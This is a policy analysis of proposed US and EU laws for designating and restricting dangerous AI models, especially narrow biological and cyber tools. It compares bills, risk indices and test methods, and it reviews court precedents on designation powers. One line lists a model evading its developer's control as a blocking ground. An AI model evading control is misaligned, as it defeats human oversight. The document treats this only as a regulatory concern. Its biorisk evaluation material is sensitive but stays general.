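Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued in September that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He wanted a law requiring truly independent monitors inside every AI company. The bill was two days old on 5 December, so critics had barely begun to respond. An obvious objection is that a licensing queue could delay a harmless or useful model, including one that defenders need to repair software.

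The SAFE AI Act would go further in some ways. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft by early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

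The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability suits a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the agent did the damage, but it suits a protein model less well because a person has to make something from the design.

Maloy defends the proposal by arguing that companies should show they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, and a law that can adapt as the technology changes. An adaptable law could let officials add narrow models later, but the sponsors describe the requirements as applying to frontier AI.

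Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three main frontier bills, ahead of MONITOR and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies might not have to meet the new standards until September 2028. Beyer says the sponsors are still collecting comments on the text.

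### Anthropic's draft and its requirement of a court order

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

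This list fits hazardous narrow models quite well, since the main worries about them are biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the draft is about frontier developers and their models. Politico found that the draft's wording mirrors California's laws. If its definition of a frontier model also mirrors theirs, the draft would not cover a small protein model, even if someone was about to make a weapon with it.

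To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

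A court step need not be very slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in other emergencies. Calvin's objection is more serious. A judge would probably consider the danger anyway, since the government has to prove it, but a statute that lists the downsides of acting and not those of waiting could tip a close case towards the developer.

Critics also object that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the laboratories they assess. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Evaluators would have to report an imminent listed risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but this only helps if their audits are thorough enough to find one. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does praise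 its provisions on company security and on failures to contain a model.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the policies sensible and said the company had advocated them since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that even as an opening offer, the draft gives lawmakers a weak starting point. Cimino has promised to revise the draft's state-law clause, which he called "not precise enough". No member of Congress is known to have introduced the draft.

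### The Senate negotiators' draft

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, according to Reuters, the negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

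A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, even if nobody listed that harm in advance. If the senators applied it to every AI firm, including small companies with dangerous narrow models, it would be the closest thing to a catch-all clause in any of these proposals. It would not help with such models if it applied only to frontier developers. Because a duty of care tends to matter after an injury, when somebody sues, the power to block a model would still need its own definition of an unsafe model.

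On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of strong state laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The reported draft would not have met the last demand. No senator is known to have introduced the draft by early December.

### The five proposals compared

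| Proposal | What coverage depends on | Can an official add a model? | Finding needed to block it | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Cost of computing and the company's revenue | Yes, as part of a class, by rule | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security on request; the appeals court in Washington |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, exact test unclear | No such power reported | None, because release needs approval | Unclear |
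| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, exact test unclear | Unclear, though sponsors promise an adaptable law | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger | Unclear, though sponsors promise due process |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers and their models | No such power reported | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | A federal court decides before any order |
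| Senate negotiators' draft | AI firms, exact test unclear | Unclear | The model is unsafe | Unclear |

A sixth bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The Secretary could use this process to raise the problem of narrow models, but Congress might take months to vote.

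### The 2024 bill that named dangerous fields

An earlier Senate bill came closer to recognising narrow models. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024 with four colleagues, including two Democrats (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

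Romney and three of the co-sponsors had published a framework for the legislation that April. The framework would cover models that passed 10^26 operations and were either broadly capable or intended by their developers for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The second option removed the generality requirement for models in the listed fields. A protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have qualified, although it would be too narrow for the FRONTIER Act. But the framework kept the computing threshold for all models, and no biological model came near it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

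### A start-up's cyber model and a university's virus model

Suppose a start-up sells online access to the 3-billion-parameter cyber model, and a university laboratory publishes the weights of a virus-design model trained with 10^24 operations. Government testers find both dangerous, but nobody has yet misused either.

As introduced, the Kill Switch Act would not cover either model. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would not cover them either if they apply only to frontier models, as their sponsors' descriptions suggest, and nor would Anthropic's draft. The Senate negotiators' draft might cover the start-up through a broad duty of care. Both models would have had a purpose listed in the 2024 framework but would have fallen far below its computing threshold.

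The Kill Switch Act would be the most likely of these bills to cover the start-up later. Homeland Security could try to write a rule covering commercial services whose skill at finding exploitable flaws exceeds some level. The start-up would then have to report incidents and keep the ability to cut off users.

The laboratory would keep the exemption for academic and non-commercial work if its licence forbade commercial use. If the licence allowed commercial use, the laboratory might lose the exemption, and a rule could cover it if the Secretary also extended the definition to downloads. But the laboratory could not comply with a duty to keep a working off switch, because the weights would already be public.

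Even with such rules in place, the Secretary could not order either model offline until a covered incident had happened.

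## Proposals to designate models by tested capability

Most of the US bills rely on a model's training cost or on an incident that has already happened. Some researchers propose a capability trigger instead, which could cover even small or specialised models. No government appears to have adopted one for biological or cyber models.

### Removing the generality test from Article 51

Qureshi and colleagues, who want the EU to regulate ESM3, suggest amending Article 51 of the AI Act so that the Commission could designate any model that met the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it was general-purpose. Nobody would then have to decide whether protein sequences are a language. They consider this remedy robust but expect the legislative process to take a long time.

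Lawmakers who amended Article 51 would also have to change the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, which assume a general-purpose model, and the articles on designation, alerts, duties and enforcement.

Annex XIII fits narrow models poorly too. Rivera puts the training compute of RFdiffusion at 2.14 × 10^20 operations, about 1/47,000 of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Only the criteria on input and output types and on evaluations would be likely to favour designating RFdiffusion, so the Commission would probably need to add a criterion for results on tests of listed dangerous capabilities.

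Qureshi and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, concluded in *Biological Tools and the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act does not easily accommodate foundation models that specialise in one field.

### Who would assess the models

A second CLTR paper, *Capability-Based Risk Assessment for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, links what leading tools can do to specific steps in a biological attack. (Rivera dates the paper to August 2024, Qureshi and colleagues to July 2025.) Assessors using this approach judge a tool by its abilities and mostly ignore its size.

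The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has also recommended that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lead regular risk assessments of the whole range of biological tools, based on published research and consultation with experts. CLTR prefers to start with these assessments because they need fewer resources than technical evaluations. Officials could assess many tools this way and then decide which, if any, to test.

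Rivera proposes a US version in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would work with scientists to identify dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. Commerce could then require private developers of models that might have these capabilities to report those models and submit them for testing before release. For federally funded research, the White House science office could require one review before the government awards a grant and another before the researchers release the model. Grant conditions could apply to university laboratories, which the Kill Switch Act and the EU's AI Act might not cover.

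The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, proposes leaving most decisions to developers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels and matches each level to the people who should have access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
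| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

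The broadest model in these examples is at level 2, and the level 4 model is a specialist. Carter and Butchello treat the ability to work across many organisms as a risk factor, but unlike the AI Act, which puts generality first, they put more weight on what a model could help someone do.

A legislature could turn this framework into a designation power by making the level 4 restrictions compulsory for any model that an authority assigned to that level. Carter and Butchello don't propose that, and they acknowledge that nobody has established best practices for assigning the levels. Yassif says NTI's next steps are to define the risk tiers clearly and develop a platform to show how managed access can work.

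Rivera thinks managed access is the wrong control for today's biological tools, because academic groups usually can't afford to run a secure online service and don't know which threats to guard against. Rivera would have the government define the dangerous capabilities first, then let national laboratories host any model that needs restrictions. That order seems right for a compulsory scheme, because a developer can't comply with a rule about dangerous capabilities until somebody has listed them.

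Any such list could leave out a large part of the field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, focuses mainly on tools that materially help with design, engineering, optimisation or experiment planning. Many tools that only classify or interpret data fall outside that main focus.

### The Global Risk Index

The largest attempt to sort biological tools by danger is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which CLTR and RAND Europe published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in a set of seminar slides, *Global Risk Index*. The assessors defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens, and found 1,131 tools. They chose 57 for closer study as a minimal set at the frontier, rated them on misuse-relevant capabilities and on maturity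 and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

The results were:

- 13 tools (23%) were Red, meaning that the assessors recommended action
- 15 tools (26%) were Amber, which calls for a follow-up assessment case by case
- 29 tools (51%) needed no immediate action.

The assessors picked the 57 because they were leading tools, so these percentages don't apply to all 1,131. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and their developers were spread across 24 countries. A fixed list would soon be out of date, and many of the developers would be outside the jurisdiction of the authority relying on it.

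The index is a good way to decide which tools to examine, but it would be weak evidence for a designation. Zakaria recommends urgently testing the tools it ranks as priorities through evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a tool. The combined score also depends partly on availability, which makes sense for ranking present dangers, but a regulator would most want to act before a release, when hardly anyone has the tool.

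RAND plans to keep this work up to date. Its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a platform that will eventually search the web for new tools, screen their technical descriptions with a language model and pass the most worrying ones to experts. The platform would give governments early warnings and developers a calculator for assessing their own models, though RAND says the calculator's result will not be a safety certificate.

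### Whether biological models add to the danger

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool increases someone's chance of causing harm, compared with their chance without it. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research on language models and biological tools. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the literature suggests no immediate risk from current models of either kind.

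Qureshi and colleagues cite two 2025 papers for the opposing view, that AI is highly likely to help people develop biological or chemical weapons. One is by Brent and McKelvey, and the other is by Luckey and colleagues at RAND. Brent and McKelvey write about foundation models such as chatbots, so their paper is weaker evidence about a model that only handles proteins.

Part of the dispute is about how much it matters to make some steps of an attack easier. As Qureshi and colleagues describe it, Peppin and colleagues think a tool would have to affect the whole chain of steps by itself to add meaningfully to real-world risk. Sandberg and Nelson argued in 2020 that easing several steps is enough to raise the chance of success. If every step has to succeed, the overall probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

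P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Suppose each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, which makes the overall chance about 0.8%. If a model raises the chance of success to 70% for four of the steps, the overall chance rises to 3%, nearly four times as high. But if one of the other three steps, such as obtaining materials, has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same help raises the overall chance from about 0.0016% to 0.006%, which is still nearly four times as high but tiny. Both sides could accept this arithmetic and disagree about how hard the steps are that the model doesn't help with.

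Newer evidence makes it harder to dismiss the models' abilities. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a blog post, summarises a 2025 finding by the US National Academies that no AI tool could design a novel virus from scratch. Zakaria describes a later experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made the viruses, and some killed *E. coli*. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and making them took a skilled team with a laboratory, so the experiment is much better evidence of what the models can do than of how much they would help an attacker. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes progress in biological tools in spring 2026 as steady and incremental, and adds that AI coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology.

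Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence is thin, and it still is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) leaves open whether a published model adds anything to what an adversary could get from published sequences and search tools. But thin evidence is a poor reason to assume that every future model will be harmless. A designation power would let an authority wait for evidence about a particular model before acting, without first settling the question for all models.

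### What current tests could prove

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval because they knew of no comparable framework for biological models. It measures how well a model predicts the genetic sequences of human viruses, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. The sequence test uses more than 10 million sequences and the mutation test about 156,000 mutations, but the severity test uses only 369 records, all for influenza A in mice.

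An authority could use such tests to find that one model predicts viral behaviour better than another, but it would find it much harder to establish that a model is dangerous. Many of these scores are correlations between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements, and Rivera warns that they are difficult to relate to risk. Rivera would prefer tests of whether a tool helps a non-expert design something hazardous, or a safe stand-in for it. But participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that specialised tools might make sophisticated actors more capable. Evaluators would therefore need to test whether a tool helps experts as well as novices.

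Tests of an open model would also need to cover modified versions that a determined user might make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that leaving viral data out of training is not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

Some researchers have tried to estimate harm from test results. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the example of AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates both to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If a regulator assumed a tenth as many deaths per epidemic,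 the same test result would give an estimate of 1,200 a year. A developer could reasonably contest a designation that depended on such an assumption.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to set numerical limits for both fields. They concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support one, but that cyber risk was more tractable because there are data on the cost of cybercrime and on what AI can do in simulated networks. For each kind of attack, they estimate:

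expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For example, 10,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $200,000 of harm per success would cause $40 million of harm. If a model raised the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm would be $72 million, or $32 million more. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the added harm for how people get the model. If restricting it to vetted users cut the added harm to a quarter of what an open online service would cause, the figure would be $8 million. If publishing the weights doubled it, the figure would be $64 million. An authority using this method might designate such a model only if the developer planned to publish its weights. Anterola and colleagues stress that many of their inputs are illustrative assumptions.

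Their evidence on AI's hacking abilities comes from general-purpose models working through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. There is no known public evaluation of a small specialised cyber model. The hypothetical model with 3 billion parameters would fail the network test because it only finds flaws, though it might be extremely good at finding them. Evaluators could instead give it programs with flaws that maintainers had found but not yet made public, and compare its results with those of existing tools. A high score would show that the model was powerful, but attackers and defenders both want tools that find flaws, so the authority would still have to judge which of them would gain more from it.

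Current methods could support a finding that a model does a listed task better than tools already available, but not a finding that a biological model would cause a certain number of deaths. A legislature should therefore avoid using a predicted death toll as the test for designation.

### A designation from alert to removal

Suppose the EU has amended the Act so that the Commission may designate any AI model that clearly outperforms publicly available tools at a dangerous task on an official list. A company in Ghent has a model that predicts how one family of human viruses may change, which helps vaccine makers prepare. It has 600 million parameters, and the company trained it on 100 billion tokens, including its own unpublished laboratory measurements. By the usual formula, that took 3.6 × 10^20 operations. The company sells access online and plans to publish the weights in four months.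 A designation might go as follows:

1. A monitoring service like RAND's notices the announcement and warns the Commission's scientific panel. A majority of the panel votes for an alert, which names the listed task and explains why the model may be good at it.
2. The AI Office obtains the model and sends it to a secure government laboratory. Evaluators ask it to predict the results of 1,000 past experiments that nobody has published, and then give the best public tool the same questions. Nobody makes or alters a virus.
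3. The model gets 620 answers right and the public tool gets 410. The official list requires a lead of at least 15 percentage points. The lead is 21 points with a margin of error of about 4, so the evaluators find that the model meets the test.
4. The Commission sends the company a draft decision with the results and gives it three weeks to reply. It also orders the company not to publish the weights in the meantime.
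5. The final decision requires the company to secure the weights, check who its customers are and report suspected misuse. Vaccine developers can still use the model online, and a laboratory with a specific approved project can have a copy.
6. The evaluators repeat the comparison every year, or sooner if the company changes the model or shows that a rival has caught up.
7. Two years later, the best public tool gets 560 answers right. The lead has fallen to 6 points, and the Commission removes the designation.

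The number of questions matters a lot in the third step. With 100 questions and the same percentages, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the evaluators could not be confident that the lead exceeded 15 points. Unpublished experiments are scarce, so for some tasks the authority might never have enough of them to reach a finding.

Under the last step, if another developer published an equally good model, the Ghent company would soon be free to publish its own, even though the danger would have increased. Removing the designation would still make sense, because restricting one company does little once anyone can download an equally capable model. But it means the authority would have to find and test rival models before they were published.

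### Starting without an agreed benchmark

The most common practical objection is that there is no agreed way to test these models. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that testing lagged behind capability even for frontier models. Biological tools pose a further problem because their inputs and outputs vary so much that a test for a model that designs proteins won't work on one that plans experiments.

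However, a regulator could begin with tests for two or three tasks that have good laboratory data, rather than one benchmark for the whole field, and add others as methods improve. Rivera wants the government to fund research on such tests. Until a task had a reliable test, the regulator could require reports about it but not restrict a model because of it. Some dangerous models would escape restriction for a while, but the regulator's decisions would be easier to defend.

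### Tools used in combination

A tool that is fairly harmless alone may become dangerous when combined with others. Zakaria warns that linking biological tools to general-purpose AI that can plan and reason fundamentally changes the risk, because the combination could make misuse easier.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested 15 general-purpose models on a protein design project that involved two specialised biological tools. Seven refused every task. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.88 out of 1 for planning the project, compared with 0.55 for 11 human experts. They also beat the experts at choosing the most promising designs. The experts scored 0.86 at running the design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and better than Gemini 3 Pro.

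No model could reliably do the whole project. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating a model's chance of completing it by multiplying its success rates on the eight practical tasks. Gemini 3 Pro always succeeded at four of them, and its rates on the other four give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 2.7%. Developers have since released more capable models, which probably have a higher chance.

In response, evaluators could test a narrow model together with a capable AI agent and a standard set of public tools, then repeat the test without the narrow model to see how much it contributed. If the result barely changed, designating that model would achieve little. The agent's provider might be the better target, and the EU can already regulate that provider if the agent runs on a general-purpose model. The seven refusals suggest that such providers can block this kind of work, at least when they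 keep control of their models.

### Keeping hazardous results secret

A malicious person could learn from a detailed test report which model to use and what to use it for. Cai and colleagues withheld the name of the virus, the properties the models had to change and the scoring method. RAND intends to reserve its detailed assessments for trusted government audiences. The Global Risk Index does not disclose which finalist tools it covers, according to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*.

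Secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes, and a developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. A reasonable compromise would be to give the developer the full results under a duty of confidence and publish only the general type of task, the score and the threshold. The authority could also delay any announcement until the restrictions were in place, because naming a model that people can still download would advertise it. The test questions would have to stay secret in any case, so developers could not train their models on the answers.

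### Models that are already public

More than 60% of the tools for which the Global Risk Index recommended action are open source, so a designation would come too late to restrict many of them.

The obvious remedy is to require developers to give notice before publishing certain models, such as those trained on new laboratory data about dangerous pathogens. Carter and Butchello already treat new experimental data as a reason to place a model at a higher risk level, and developers know from the start whether they are using such data. The notice period would need to be long enough for testing, perhaps three months. Academic groups would resent the delay, so the requirement should apply to as few models as possible.

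Testing a model after its release can still be useful, because the results could improve the screening of DNA orders. Rivera describes a study in which several popular screening programs missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned, after which developers updated the programs. An authority that found a public model dangerous could privately send its results to the developers of screening software, whether or not it designated the model.

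## Due process and predictability

Designation lets officials decide that rules apply to one developer and not to its competitors. A wrong decision can ruin a company, and developers can't plan for a decision they can't foresee. Officials already have similar powers over drugs, insurers and online platforms, and courts have ruled on many of the same complaints about those powers.

### Acting before a hearing

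If an authority orders a start-up to take its only product offline before hearing from it, the company's customers may have left by the time it gets a hearing. The officials will have heard only one side, perhaps a competitor's, and may have made a mistake that the developer could have pointed out within an hour.

US drug law has allowed something similar since 1984. Adding a drug permanently to the federal schedules typically took 6 to 12 months, and traffickers used the delay to sell "designer drugs", which differed slightly from banned ones. Congress therefore let the Attorney General temporarily put a substance in schedule I, the strictest category, if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Section 811(h) of title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to publish the grounds 30 days beforehand and consider the drug's history of abuse, the scale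 of that abuse and the risk to public health. The manufacturer gets no hearing, and the order "is not subject to judicial review".

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Agents found a laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, and prosecutors charged the couple with making Euphoria, a drug covered by a temporary order. Their lawyer argued that the Attorney General had "unchecked power", according to the case transcript.

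The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that the "imminent hazard" standard, the required factors and the notice period limited the discretion of the Attorney General, who also had to make the ordinary findings for schedule I, such as a high potential for abuse. The bar on judicial review only postponed a challenge by up to 18 months, and a defendant could contest the order at a criminal trial in the meantime. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that the ability to contest the order at trial was essential. Congress has since doubled both time limits on temporary orders, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, so an order can now last up to three years.

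*Touby* gives less support to summary orders against AI developers than it appears to, because the Toubys argued about who may make law, not about a right to be heard. A better precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to halt mining immediately if it created an imminent danger. The statute set specific standards, and the mine's operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An emergency order against a model could probably meet the same conditions.

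The 30 days' notice would be harder to copy, because a developer with a month's warning can publish the weights before the order takes effect. The authority would have to forbid publication during the notice period, and the ban should be short because it would itself take effect before a hearing.

The factors in drug law also mostly concern past abuse. An unreleased model has no history of abuse, so officials would have to rely on tests and forecasts.

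### Arbitrary findings

If officials only have to show that a model "could" contribute to a disaster, they can designate almost any model. They may also lean towards restriction, because the public will blame them for missing a real danger but may never notice that they restricted a harmless model.

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators created after the 2008 crisis, has a power of this kind. It can place a company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated the insurer MetLife by nine votes to one in December 2014. By then MetLife had been given 17 months' notice and a hearing, had met with staff 12 times, and had submitted more than 21,000 pages.

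In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the Council's designation of MetLife. The Council had promised in published guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It had also said that a threat had to be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy", but it never estimated the damage. For example, it noted that the holders of $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses", without projecting how large the losses would be or how they would spread. Collyer accepted that the Council could change its approach if it acknowledged the change and gave reasons, but the Council insisted that nothing had changed.

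The judge's other ground was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the company argued that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken it.

The ruling suggests that an authority could lose a case about an AI model if it repeated the Council's mistake by listing everything a protein model might help someone make, without comparing the model with the tools that person already had. Its decision would be much easier to defend if tests showed that the model outperformed public tools on a specific task. Officials would also have to consider the vaccine or security research that a restriction would delay. The precedent is only moderately strong, because the government dropped its appeal in 2018 and no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

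In its 2019 guidance, the Council said it would look first at risky activities across the industry and designate a company only if the benefits justified the costs. It also committed to assessing how likely the company was to get into distress. RegReport's *Guidance 'transforms' non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019) describes "off ramps" that let a company deal with the risk before or after designation. New guidance in 2023 dropped the assessment of likelihood. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would restore it, along with the cost-benefit test, and have the Council identify steps that could make a designation unnecessary. Lofchie's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations* explains that companies would generally have 180 days to act. The Council was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Department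 of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has not designated a company since MetLife, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee had not met in five years. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other groups, warns that the 2026 proposal would make risky firms harder to designate.

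Politics explains part of this, since some of the Council's members dislike the power and one wants Congress to abolish it. But the history also suggests that officials may stop using a power if a legislature adds too many steps to it. A process as long as MetLife's would be too slow if a developer planned to publish a model's weights next month.

### Vague criteria and legal certainty

People should be able to tell whether a law applies to them. Annex XIII of the AI Act gives the European Commission seven criteria without weights or minimum scores, so two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a model qualifies. A company that can't tell whether its model qualifies may abandon a useful product or move it to a country with clearer rules.

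EU law recognises this concern as the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable. Two recent cases are relevant, but neither settles the question for AI models.

*Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), decided by the EU General Court, concerned the Commission's designation of TikTok's owner as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds for size and users. The company can rebut this presumption only with arguments that "manifestly" call it into question. ByteDance argued that TikTok was challenging established companies and had no entrenched position. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the court agreed that this had been true in 2018 but found that TikTok had since strengthened its position, even after Meta and Alphabet launched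 competing services.

According to Lawyers Week's *Digital Markets Act*, the court also found that the Commission had applied the right standard of proof, and that the Commission's errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments did not affect the outcome. It rejected complaints about the rights of the defence and equal treatment. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* lists ByteDance's three main arguments, and legal certainty is not one of them. The case is therefore better evidence for presumptions than for open-ended criteria. ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice has held a hearing (Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*).

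Zalando, an online fashion shop, invoked legal certainty to contest the Commission's decision to designate it as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. The Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Zalando sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and it argued that only people who saw the other sellers' products should count. The Commission counted all 83.3 million users, according to eucrim.

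The General Court upheld the designation in September 2025. Zalando couldn't separate the two groups of users, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed to the other sellers (Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*). The court also held that the rules did not breach legal certainty, equal treatment or proportionality, reasoning that marketplaces of this size pose a high risk (heise online's *Classification as VLOP*). Zalando complained that there was still no common method for counting users, and said it would appeal.

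The Zalando ruling helps an authority whose measurements are imperfect. A court may accept a test that is hard to apply, especially if the company controls the missing information. For instance, a developer that kept no records of its training data might not be able to challenge a designation because those records are missing.

But both companies had passed a numerical threshold. The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission designate a company that falls below such a threshold, after a market investigation, as it did for Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024. That route is much closer to designation under Annex XIII, and it was not at issue in either ruling. A legislature that wanted to be safe from legal challenge would define each dangerous task and set a threshold score for it.

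US courts apply a similar principle, especially to criminal penalties. A 1986 statute treats unlisted drugs as controlled if they are substantially similar to listed ones and meant for human consumption. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the drug was controlled, or knew the features that made it so. This requirement reduced the justices' concern about vagueness. A catch-all clause for AI models would be fairer if developers likewise faced prison only when they knew what their models could do.

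### What a developer can know before training

A developer can estimate at the start of a project whether training will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can't be sure whether the model will beat public tools at designing toxins until after training and testing. By then the developer has spent the money, and investors can't easily price that risk. A later tester might also find a better way to draw out the same ability, so the model's legal status could change without any new training.

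Another advantage of computing thresholds is that officials can't easily use them against a company they dislike. The R Street Institute complained that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was not based on published criteria and came without prior notice.

An objection to a fixed compute threshold is that a developer can stay below it and still produce a dangerous model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify several techniques that reduce training compute. Distillation might reduce it by up to about a factor of ten, so a model that needed 3 × 10^25 operations from scratch might need only 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can also often replace about 99% of the training compute. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed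 for other purposes.

Some rules, such as California's law and the FRONTIER Act, already close part of the gap by counting later fine-tuning. But extra corrections make a threshold harder to calculate, which weakens the main argument for having one.

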